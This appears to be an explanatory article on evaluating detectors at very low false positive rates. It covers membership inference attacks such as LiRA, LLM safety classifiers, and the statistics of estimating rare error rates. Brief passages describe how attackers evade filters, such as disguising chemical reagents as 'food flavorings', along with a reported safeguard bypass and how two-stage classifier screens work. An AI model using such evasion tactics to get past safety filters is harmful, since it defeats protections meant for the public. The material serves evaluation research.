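# Reporting Detection Rates at Very Low False Positive Rates

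## Thresholds, error rates and the two kinds of detector

A detector here is any procedure that examines a case and either flags it or lets it pass. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate measures how much a detector catches when its user will tolerate almost no false alarms. For example, a detector might catch 12% of the cases it should flag while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of those it should not.

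Researchers use the measure particularly for two kinds of detector, membership inference attacks and safety filters. Membership inference attacks guess whether a record was in a machine-learning model's training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) describes a recent consensus on judging these attacks at very low false positive rates, 0.1% or less. Safety filters block harmful requests to a language model or harmful outputs from it, and some developers now tune them to false positive rates in the same range.

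### From a score to two error rates

Most detectors output a score rather than a yes or no, and flag every case that scores above a chosen threshold. To measure how well a threshold works, an evaluator needs labeled test cases. Positives are cases the detector should flag, such as training members or harmful exchanges, and negatives are cases it should not flag, such as non-members or benign exchanges. The true positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of positives that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that it flags.

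The table is a worked example with invented counts. It assumes one detector with scores between 0 and 1, tested on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

| Threshold | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 800 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 450 | 300 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.001 |

Each row is an operating point, the pair of FPR and TPR that one threshold gives. The detector is the same in every row, so "it catches 80%" and "it catches 12%" are both true, and neither figure means much without its FPR. The two rates have separate denominators, so doubling the number of negatives in the test would roughly double the false alarms but leave the FPR unchanged. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) prefer this pair of rates for that reason in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, since an attacker often does not know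 how common members are in the population.

As the threshold moves from above the highest score to below the lowest, the operating points trace the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, and ends in the top right, where it flags everything. If the scores carry no information, the curve is the diagonal between these two corners.

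The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number. It is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for a detector that ranks every positive above every negative. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Joining the three points of the example to each other and to the corners with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.83. The strip to the left of FPR 0.001 contributes 0.00006 to that total.

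The same strip is invisible on a plot with linear axes. If the horizontal axis is ten centimetres long, an FPR of 0.001 lies a tenth of a millimetre from its left end, inside the thickness of the line. A logarithmic axis gives every factor of ten the same width, so on an axis running from 0.00001 to 1, the same rate is four centimetres from the left end. Carlini and colleagues use logarithmic scales for both rates because the TPR may also be small at low FPRs. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so an operating point with no false positives cannot be shown.

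### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger, who trains a model, and an attacker. In the version that Carlini and colleagues use, it runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some larger distribution of data and trains a model on it, the target model.
2. The challenger flips a coin that the attacker cannot see. Heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. Tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same distribution, one that is not in the training set.
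3. The challenger shows the attacker the record, together with its correct label.
4. The attacker, who may query the target model and draw more data from the same distribution, guesses "member" or "non-member", and wins if the guess matches the coin.

Experimenters run many rounds of this game on a single model. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and held out another 25,000. That one model supplied 25,000 positives and 25,000 negatives.

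Membership can itself be sensitive. If a model was trained on the records of patients with HIV, confirming that someone's record was among them reveals the diagnosis. Jebreel and colleagues give this example but consider the attacks a weak threat in practice, partly because a training set rarely covers a whole population and a person can plausibly say that a match came from someone similar. For an attack to be a threat, they also require it to be reliable, to need only modest resources, and to work against accurate models that do nearly as well on new data as on their training data. The game measures only how often the attacker guesses correctly, not what a correct guess would reveal or the resources it took.

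The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on members, so the attacker takes low loss as a sign of membership. But some records are easy for any model. When Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, they found that some images had low loss even in models that were not trained on them, while the loss on others depended heavily on whether they had been in the training set. A single cut-off on the loss cannot separate an easy non-member from a hard record that the model has memorised.

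### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

To interpret a record's score, the attacker needs to compare how the record would score if the model had trained on it with how it would score otherwise. Shadow models provide this comparison. The attacker trains them in the same way as the target model but chooses the data, and so knows which records each one trained on. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Shokri and colleagues, who in 2017 used shadow models' outputs on known members and non-members to train a second classifier to guess membership. Later researchers used fewer shadow models and no second classifier. Carlini and colleagues built on this work when they introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still treats as the main benchmark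 for attacks that use shadow models.

For one record, LiRA works like this. The attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of data, half of them with the record included and half without it. Each shadow model assigns some confidence p, between 0 and 1, to the record's correct label. Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker converts each into a logit, s = log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and turns out to follow a normal curve fairly well. The attacker then fits one normal curve to the scores from models trained with the record ("in") and another to the scores from models trained without it ("out"). A normal curve needs only a mean μ and a variance σ², and far fewer shadow models suffice for that than for estimating the full shape of each distribution. Finally the attacker reads the score s from the target model and divides the height of one curve at that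 point by the height of the other:

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

If Λ exceeds the threshold, the attacker guesses "member".

Suppose, for example, that the target model gives two records the same confidence, 99.3%, which is a logit of 5. Record A is unusual, and shadow models give it an average logit of 2 when trained without it and 5 when trained with it. Record B is easy, and the averages are 6 and 6.5. If every curve has a standard deviation of 1, Λ is about 90 for record A and about 0.54 for record B. The same output from the target model is therefore strong evidence of membership for A and slight evidence against it for B, while an attack on the raw loss would treat the two alike.

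The Neyman–Pearson lemma is the reason for using this ratio. Among all tests with a given FPR, the test that flags whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold has the highest TPR. Adding a score to the set that triggers a flag raises the FPR in proportion to how often non-members get that score, and raises the TPR in proportion to how often members get it. The likelihood ratio measures the gain in TPR relative to the increase in FPR, so the best test adds the scores with the highest ratios first.

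The guarantee holds for the exact distributions, which LiRA does not have. An exact test would compare the probability of the entire trained model under the two hypotheses, which nobody can compute. LiRA replaces the model with one number and the true distributions with fitted curves, so the lemma motivates the attack but does not prove it optimal. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) defines the LiRA score as the logarithm of Λ, which leaves the ranking of records, and therefore the ROC curve, unchanged.

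One set of shadow models can serve every record in a dataset, provided each model trains on a random half of the data so that every record is in the training set of half the models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for most datasets. They report that a CIFAR-10 model takes six minutes to train, so training 256 one after another takes about 26 hours. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) write that newer attacks can do better on limited resources but do not beat LiRA once the attacker has more than 128 shadow models. They also note that a separate variance for each record gives stronger results with about 64 or more models, while a single shared variance is more stable with fewer.

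The procedure so far is online LiRA. It has an awkward requirement: the attacker must train new models after learning which record is in question, because half of them have to include it. Offline LiRA avoids this. The attacker trains shadow models in advance, none of them on the records to be tested, and fits only the "out" curve. The score then depends on how improbable the target's confidence would be for a non-member:

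Λ_offline = 1 − Pr[Z > s], where Z follows N(μ_out, σ²_out)

For record A, a score of 5 lies three standard deviations above the "out" mean of 2, and a non-member would score higher with probability 0.00135. An attacker who flags a record only when this probability is below 0.001 would narrowly fail to flag record A. The offline attacker does not know how much training on the record would have changed its score, but this reduces the attack's power only modestly. At an FPR of 0.1%, Carlini and colleagues measured a TPR at most 20% lower than the online attack's with the same number of shadow models.

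### Filters for harmful outputs

A filter is a classifier that checks the messages between a language model and its users and flags harmful requests or outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a filter from two fine-tuned language models. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the reply as the guarded model produces it and, at each token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

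The filter triggers if the estimate at any token crosses the threshold, so a reply's effective score is its highest token estimate, and a long harmless answer has more chances to trigger the filter than a short one. To measure how often the filter interrupts harmless conversations, an evaluator therefore has to count false positives per exchange, not per token.

A reply can look innocent when read without its question. For instance, attackers have told models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation that led to it. To save computing, they placed a less compute-intensive screen in front of it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final arrangement, in which a probe scores all traffic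 and only what it flags goes to a stronger classifier for a decision. A probe is a very simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input.

A false alarm by the screen uses computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so the screen's threshold can be low. In an earlier two-stage version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The system refuses only what both stages flag, so the pair can flag no more than 0.1% of WildChat and can catch no more harmful exchanges than the weaker stage would catch alone.

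A flagged request is not always refused. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers on Claude Fable models check every request, along with the files, search results and stored memory that the model reads. Many flagged requests are answered by a less capable model instead. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer.

### Assigned labels, judged labels and people who adapt

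In the membership game, the experimenter decides which records go into training, so every label is correct. Labels for harmfulness are judgments, and people disagree about them. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had annotators label 1,275 difficult prompts, to which an ensemble of classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The new labels matched the original dataset's labels for 72% of prompts. People would surely disagree less about ordinary traffic, since these prompts were picked for their difficulty.

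Even rare labelling errors matter at an FPR of 0.001, however. If one exchange in a thousand in a test set labelled benign is actually harmful, a flawless filter would flag exactly those exchanges and have a measured FPR of 0.001. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, reports that a notable portion of the classifier's apparent false positives had debatable labels when its developers inspected them, and concludes that the true FPR is lower than the benchmarks showed. That is plausible but one-sided, because a review of disagreements between the classifier and the labels misses the false positives that occur when a harmless prompt is wrongly labelled harmful and the classifier also flags it.

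Written rules leave less room for judgment. Sharma and colleagues' rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. The rules then determine what counts as a false positive, and they can forbid a legitimate request. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules that summer to exempt benign uses and retrained the classifier on them. In testing, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The figure doesn't show how much of the drop came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower definition of a positive.

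The two kinds of detector also differ in whether their inputs are changed to evade them. A model's owner can train in ways that make membership inference harder, but the records don't change in response to the detector. People who want harmful output change their requests to get past a filter and reuse the ones that work. A filter's TPR therefore describes a particular set of attacks at a particular time, while its FPR depends on users who mostly have no reason to evade it.

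In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier and reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That detection rate is for one known attack. The classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding. Some of this is deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin", so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material.

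## The case for fixing a low false positive rate

Until 2021, researchers mostly judged membership inference attacks by AUC or by balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Carlini and colleagues argued that neither metric shows whether an attack can identify any member with confidence. They proposed reporting the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate of 0.1% or less. They reasoned that a false positive is worse for an attacker than a miss, that an attack violates privacy even if it exposes only a few people, and that average metrics reflect neither.

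### Unequal errors and harm to a few

False positives do more harm than missed detections, and the difference is clearest in training data extraction. The attacker generates a large amount of text with a language model, then uses a membership inference attack to pick out the passages that the model memorised from its training data. Missing a memorised passage leaves the attacker with one passage fewer, but flagging an invented one leads the attacker to mistake it for real data. Balanced accuracy gives the two errors equal weight.

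The second premise is that the harm falls on each person identified. If an attack reveals that a patient is in a medical dataset, its failure on everyone else doesn't help that patient. An attack that reliably identifies 25 people out of 25,000 has therefore breached the privacy of those 25. This assumes that membership is worth hiding, which Jebreel and colleagues doubt for most datasets. But their doubt applies to every measure of an attack's success, including accuracy, so it doesn't favour any of them.

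### Two attacks with the same accuracy

To show what an average conceals, Carlini and colleagues imagine two attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest. Attack B is right about any given user with probability 50.05%. Their balanced accuracies are equal:

A: 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005

B: 0.5005

An attacker can act on what A reveals about its 0.1% of users, while B's guesses are practically useless. AUC barely separates the two. If B answers only yes or no and errs equally in both directions, its AUC is 0.5005, against 0.501 for A. (The paper puts A's AUC at about 51%, which is too high, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

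The TPR at a low FPR does separate the two attacks, but the size of the gap depends on the FPR chosen. Attack A flags 0.1% of members with no false positives. To reach an FPR of 0.1%, it must add random guesses, which flag another 0.1% of members and bring its TPR to 0.2%. Attack B can reach the same FPR by keeping a small random subset of its "member" answers, which gives it a TPR of 0.1002%, so A's TPR is only about twice B's. At an FPR of 0.001%, the TPR is 0.101% for A and 0.001% for B, a ratio of about a hundred.

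### The loss attack on CIFAR-10

The same thing happens with real attacks. Carlini and colleagues ran the simple loss attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 92% of new images correctly. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, which suggests a moderate leak. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack is most confident of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. If that 1% means 500 of the 50,000 images, the attack flagged 240 members and 260 non-members, a TPR of 0.96% at an FPR of 1.04%. Flagging images at random would have done slightly better. At an FPR of 0.1% the TPR was 0%, and the attack did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

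The attack's 60% accuracy came from images with high loss. The 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members. Training seldom leaves a member with a high loss, so a high loss is good evidence that a record was not used in training. An attack that reliably identified members but not non-members could have the same accuracy and would be far more dangerous.

AUC has a similar fault because it averages over every FPR, including rates that no attacker would accept. For a detector that guesses at random, three quarters of the area comes from FPRs above 50%. Carlini and colleagues tested several ways of scaling the model's confidence in their own attack. The AUCs were all between 68% and 72%, but the TPRs at low FPRs differed by orders of magnitude. When they trained the shadow models on images from a different source than the target model's training images, the TPR at low FPRs fell but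 the AUC rose considerably. They left the explanation to future work.

*ImpMIA* (2025) describes a more recent case in which GradNorm, an older attack, looked competitive with a new one on average measures. GradNorm relies on the model's confidence, and the model happened to have low confidence on the non-members in that test. At an FPR of 0.01%, GradNorm had a TPR of 0.11%, while the new attack had a TPR of 2.76%.

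### What LiRA gained

The existing attacks ranked differently when judged at low FPRs. The table gives Carlini and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10. Sablayrolles and colleagues' 2019 attack estimates a separate loss cut-off for each record. Long and colleagues' attack makes confident guesses only about unusual records, which in this test were the 10% least like their nearest neighbour.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at FPR 0.1% | TPR at FPR 0.001% |
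|---|---|---|---|
| Loss attack | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Among the four earlier attacks, Long and colleagues' has the lowest accuracy but the highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. LiRA's TPR at that FPR was almost four times as high, and at an FPR of 0.001% it identified about 20 times as many members as the best earlier attack. The gain was small on text. For a small language model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 1.4%, compared with 1.1% for the best earlier attack.

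LiRA's figures also depend heavily on how the target model was trained. In *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) ran LiRA against image classifiers trained with and without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Without augmentation, LiRA's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 19.56%. With all the alterations they tried, it fell to 0.18%, while the model's accuracy on new images rose from about 77% to 89%. LiRA's 8.4% therefore applies to one training recipe from 2021 and is a poor guide to how exposed a current model is.

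### When positives are rare

Computer security researchers have long been concerned with keeping false positive rates low. Carlini and colleagues cite work on malware, network intrusion, phishing and spam, going back to a 1998 spam filter. In intrusion detection, however, the usual argument starts from the rarity of attacks rather than the harm each false alarm does.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) assumes a small computer network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them caused by intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest raises about 30 alarms a day, two thirds of them real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. The detection rate matters much less. Cutting it from 100% to 70%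 at the lower FPR reduces the share of real alarms from about 66% to 58%. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had FPRs around one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000.

The share of flagged cases that are truly positive is the positive predictive value (PPV), or precision. If π is the share of positives among all the cases examined, then

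PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

For example, if 1% of 10,000 people are members, an attack with a TPR of 10% flags 10 of the 100 members. At an FPR of 0.1%, it also flags about 10 of the 9,900 non-members, so the PPV is about 50%. At an FPR of 1%, it flags 99 non-members, and the PPV is about 9%. In the balanced game, where half the candidates are members, the PPVs at the same two FPRs are 99% and 91%.

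Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) raised this problem before LiRA appeared, in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. They gave the example of a model trained on the patients a hospital admitted during an epidemic, where the candidates are everyone in the city. They also showed how misleading the older measures can be. A common one, membership advantage, is the TPR minus the FPR. With 100 non-members for every member, an attack with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% has an advantage of 0.98, yet only about half its flags are correct.

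Some attacks remain precise when non-members outnumber members. On shopping records, an attack that Jayaraman and colleagues tuned for precision had an average PPV of 98% with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 97.5% with ten non-members per member. The target models were badly overfitted, which makes the attack easier. Their accuracy was 100% on training data and 71% on new data.

Carlini and colleagues preferred the TPR and FPR to precision because the prevalence of members is often unknown. Jebreel and colleagues reply that membership is usually rare, so a low FPR alone is not enough to show that an attack is reliable. They call an attack reliable if its PPV is at least 95% when 10% of candidates are members. One attack on CIFAR-10 had a TPR of 1.5% at an FPR of 0.1%. Its PPV is 93.75% in the balanced game, but 62.5% when 10% of candidates are members. Of the 61 attack-dataset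 pairs they reviewed, 16 met this standard. The original papers reported too little to judge some of the others.

LiRA passed on CIFAR-10 because of its result at an FPR of 0.001%, where a TPR of 2.2% gives a PPV of 99.6%. It would have failed at an FPR of 0.1%, where its TPR of 8.4% gives a PPV of 90.3%. Both PPVs are calculated from published rates and assume that one record in ten is a member. When Jebreel and Sánchez measured LiRA's PPV, thresholds that missed their intended FPR lowered it further.

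The choice of 10% is also a judgment, and the right figure depends on what the attacker already knows. In an example from *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), the attacker knows that a patient took part in one of two medical studies and has access to a model from each, so a figure near 50% is realistic.

The PPV formula has a second form that shows what a given prevalence demands:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

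A PPV of 95% makes the left side 19. If 10% of candidates are members, the TPR must then be at least 171 times the FPR, so an attack with an FPR of 0.1% needs a TPR of at least 17.1%. If 1% are members, the TPR must be at least 1,881 times the FPR. An attack with an FPR of 0.1% cannot meet that requirement, because its PPV would be only 91% even if it caught every member.

Carlini and colleagues are right to recommend reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR). Anyone can use these two rates to calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) for the prevalence they face, but a PPV on its own can't be carried over to another population. The critics are right that there is nothing special about an FPR of 0.1%, and that an attacker searching for rare members needs a much lower one.

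### Controlling the share of false flags

An attacker with a list of candidates can also aim at precision directly. The false discovery rate is the expected share of non-members among the flagged records, so an attacker who holds it at 5% can expect about 95% of flags to be correct. Zhao, Qian and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, built a procedure that does this on top of an existing attack:

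1. Score a set of records known to be non-members, the calibration set.
2. For each candidate, compute a number p, roughly the share of the calibration set that looks at least as much like a member as the candidate does. A small p is evidence of membership.
3. Sort the T candidates from the smallest p to the largest, and find the last position k at which p is no larger than α × k / T, where α is the chosen limit on false discoveries. Flag the first k candidates.

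With 1,000 candidates and α at 5%, flagging 500 of them requires the 500th smallest p-value to be at most 0.025, while flagging only 10 requires the tenth smallest to be at most 0.0005. The cut-off therefore becomes stricter when few candidates look like members, whereas a fixed FPR of 0.1% does not adjust to how many do.

The procedure limits the false discovery rate to α times the share of non-members among the candidates, under assumptions about how the calibration records resemble the true non-members. Zhao and colleagues report the measured rate for candidate lists that were 25% or 50% non-members. For lists with up to ten non-members per member, they report the AUC, which doesn't show whether the limit held. In a test with LiRA where half the candidates were non-members and α was 0.15, the measured rate was 0.145. That is within α but almost twice their theorem's limit of 0.075, perhaps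 because the attacker's own models only approximate the target.

The method is less convenient than a fixed FPR for comparing attacks. Its threshold depends on the batch of candidates, so the same attack will have a different TPR on a batch with fewer members.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

For some users, missing a record is worse than flagging one wrongly. A copyright owner may want to find every one of their works in a model's training data, and a developer may want to remove every unauthorised record from a training set. Both would rather check some extra records by hand than overlook one. For these users, *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a mirror-image measure, the true negative rate at a low false negative rate. The false negative rate is the share of members (records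 in the training data) that the attack misses, and the true negative rate is the share of non-members that it correctly leaves unflagged. At a false negative rate of 0.1%, the attack flags 99.9% of members, and the true negative rate shows what share of non-members users don't have to check.

Ranking attacks by TPR at a low FPR can give the opposite order from ranking them by true negative rate at a low false negative rate. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues compared LiRA with a simpler attack that thresholds the model's confidence in the correct label. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA had a TPR of 1.38% and the confidence attack 0.36%. At a false negative rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true negative rate was 0.74% and the confidence attack's was 17.10%. Out of 10,000 non-members, a copyright owner could therefore skip checking 1,710 with the confidence attack and 74 with LiRA.

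This fits the loss attack's results on the same kind of images, where low confidence was a sure sign of a non-member. The order does not reverse on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the confidence attack beat LiRA on both measures. The benchmark's version of LiRA is also weak, with a TPR on CIFAR-10 far below the 8.4% that Carlini and colleagues reported.

Some security teams share the copyright owner's preference. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) presents a detector for malicious commands that misuse a computer's own tools. Its developers got far more false alarms than they expected and traced them to the rarity of real attacks. They still judged it better to have analysts sift the alarms than to risk missing an attack. Axelsson worried that people stop reading alarms that are nearly always false.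 Which view is right depends on how many alarms a team can read in a day, and neither accuracy nor the FPR alone gives that number.

Safety filters are a mixed case, because a missed harmful exchange may do far more damage than a wrongful refusal. Standard decision theory combines the costs with rarity. To minimise the expected cost, a detector should flag a case when its likelihood ratio (how much more probable its score is for a positive than for a negative) exceeds

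(1 − π) / π × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

Suppose that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and that one miss is as bad as 100 wrongful refusals. A filter should then flag only scores that are at least about 100 times as common among harmful exchanges as among benign ones. This makes the TPR at least about 100 times the FPR, and since the TPR cannot exceed 100%, the FPR cannot exceed about 1%. If one miss is as bad as 10,000 refusals, the required ratio falls to about 1, and a low FPR is no longer necessary. The case for a low FPR in a filter therefore depends mainly on how rare harmful exchanges are, whereas in data extraction it depends on misses doing little harm.

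### One level or the whole curve

There is no principled reason to choose a false positive rate of exactly 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues use both 0.1% and 0.001%, and the choice can change which attack looks better. In their CIFAR-10 results, Long and colleagues' attack has a higher detection rate than Sablayrolles and colleagues' at 0.1%, but a lower one at 0.001%.

The choice can also decide whether there seems to be a leak at all. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports a LiRA attack on a model trained with a little added noise to protect individual records. The TPR was 0% at an FPR of 1% and 7.69% at an FPR of 3%. A paper that gave only the first figure would suggest that the noise had worked. (One success among 13 members would also give 7.69%, so the jump may reflect very few records.)

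Carlini and colleagues propose publishing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes and treating any single rate as a summary for quick comparison. Rahmani and colleagues also consider the logarithmic curve the best way to judge an attack. A reader who expects one member in a hundred can use the curve to look up the TPR at the FPR they need, and authors can't report only the FPR at which their attack beats the others. The curve is less useful to the copyright owner, because a logarithmic TPR axis squeezes everything between 90% and 100% into a thin strip at the top. Chen and colleagues plot the false negative rate against the FPR instead.

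Curves that cross don't give a single ranking of attacks, so some researchers still want one number. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports a partial AUC, the area under the low-FPR part of the curve, as a steadier summary than the TPR at one point. Researchers again have to choose a cutoff, this time the upper limit of that part, and the area depends mostly on the TPRs at FPRs just below it. If the limit is 1% and the area is computed on ordinary axes, FPRs under 0.1% contribute at most a tenth of the area. Two attacks with the same partial AUC could therefore still have very different TPRs at 0.1% FPR.

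The 2025 survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* recommends reporting the TPR at false positive rates of 0.1% and 1% alongside the AUC, as long as the test has enough records to estimate them reliably.

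## How many negative trials a rate near 0.001 requires

Whether a test has enough negatives depends on how many false alarms it produces, and at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.001, or 0.1%, that number is small. The same detector might flag 10 of 10,000 negatives in one test and 6 or 15 in the next.

### False positives as a binomial count

Suppose that the detector flags each negative with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then p is the true FPR, the rate that an endless supply of negatives would give. The number of false positives among n negatives follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a heavily weighted coin. Its mean is n × p and its standard deviation is √(n × p × (1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative standard error of the measured rate:

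√((1 − p) / (n × p)) ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

The approximation works because 1 − p is almost 1 at low rates. The precision of the estimate depends on the expected number of false positives, n × p, and not on the number of trials alone. With 10,000 negatives, the relative error is about 10% for a true rate of 1%, 32% for a rate of 0.1% and 100% for a rate of 0.01%. Halving the error takes four times as many negatives.

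About 95% of tests give a rate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, provided the expected number of false positives is not too small. For a margin of ±10% of the true rate, 1.96 / √(n × p) must equal 0.1, where n is the number of negatives and p is the true rate. This requires about 384 expected false positives, or about 384,000 negatives at a true rate of 0.1%.

The table is a worked example that assumes a true FPR of 0.1% and independent negative trials. The last column gives the exact 95% confidence interval when the test produces the expected number of false positives.

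| Negatives | Expected false positives | Relative standard error | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.048% to 0.18% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 18% | 0.067% to 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.081% to 0.12% |
| 384,000 | 384 | 5% | 0.090% to 0.11% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.094% to 0.106% |

If a detector's true false positive rate is 0.1%, a test on 1,000 negatives has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of producing no false positives, a 37% chance of producing exactly one, and a 26% chance of producing two or more. The measured rate could therefore easily be 0%, 0.1% or 0.2%.

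Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, call an FPR estimate near 0.1% from 10,000 negatives "extremely noisy", because one or two more or fewer false positives change it noticeably. They also show how noise in the estimated rates affects precision, or positive predictive value (PPV). In their example, a detector has a true positive rate (TPR) of 60% ± 6 percentage points and an FPR of 0.1% ± 0.01 percentage points. They prove that with these margins, each a tenth of its estimate, the range of possible precisions is at most 10 percentage points wide, however rare positives are.

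If the margin on the FPR grows to just 0.05 points, the guaranteed limit rises to 50 points. The actual range reaches 31 points when about one case in 700 is positive. At that prevalence, the precision formula gives anything from 34% to 66%, so an analyst could not tell whether most of the alarms were real.

Brabec and colleagues also warn against discarding negatives to give the test set a realistic share of positives. They used an image classifier to find agamas, a kind of lizard, in a collection where one picture in 1,000 showed one. To estimate precision at a prevalence of one in 100, an evaluator can either keep every picture and put the new prevalence into the formula, or discard about nine tenths of the negatives. When they discarded negatives in 30 separate trials, the resulting curves of precision against TPR varied considerably, although each sample still held 5,000 pictures. Discarding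 nine tenths of the negatives multiplies the relative error of the FPR by √10, or about 3.2.

### Exact and approximate intervals

The intervals in the table are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For 10 false positives in 10,000 negatives, the upper limit is 0.184%, the true rate at which 10 or fewer false positives would occur only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.048%, the rate at which 10 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time. The interval extends further above the estimate of 0.1% than below it.

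A more familiar formula replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve. If p̂ is the measured rate, the interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

For 10 in 10,000, the normal formula gives 0.038% to 0.162%, which is too low at both ends. For 1 in 1,000, it gives −0.10% to 0.30%. A rate cannot be negative, and the upper end is below the exact interval's 0.56%. For 100 in 100,000, the two methods nearly agree. The normal formula is worst when the test finds no false positives, because its interval then contains only zero.

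ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard for testing fingerprint readers, face recognition and similar systems, notes that the normal approximation often gives negative confidence limits and suggests the bootstrap instead. An evaluator redraws many samples from the test results, with replacement, and measures how much the rate varies among them. But this doesn't help when the test produced no false positives, because every redrawn sample will also have none.

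Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests, and often more, so they are a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval, a common compromise, runs from 0.054% to 0.184% for 10 in 10,000. The choice between the two hardly matters at these counts. The normal formula, however, can make a detector look better than the data justify.

### No false positives and the rule of three

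A test that finds no false positives still puts an upper limit on the FPR. If the true rate is p, n negatives produce no false positives with probability (1 − p)^n. The limit is the rate that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

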